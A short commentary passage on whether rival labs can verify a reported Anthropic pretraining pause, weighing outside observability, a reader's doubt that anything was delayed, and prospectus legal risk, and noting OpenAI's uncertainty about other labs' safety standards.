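A pause can persuade rivals only if they believe it is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause delayed nothing. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus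 carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could check the dates, but without them a rival has to take the pause on trust. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI often makes its own safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.
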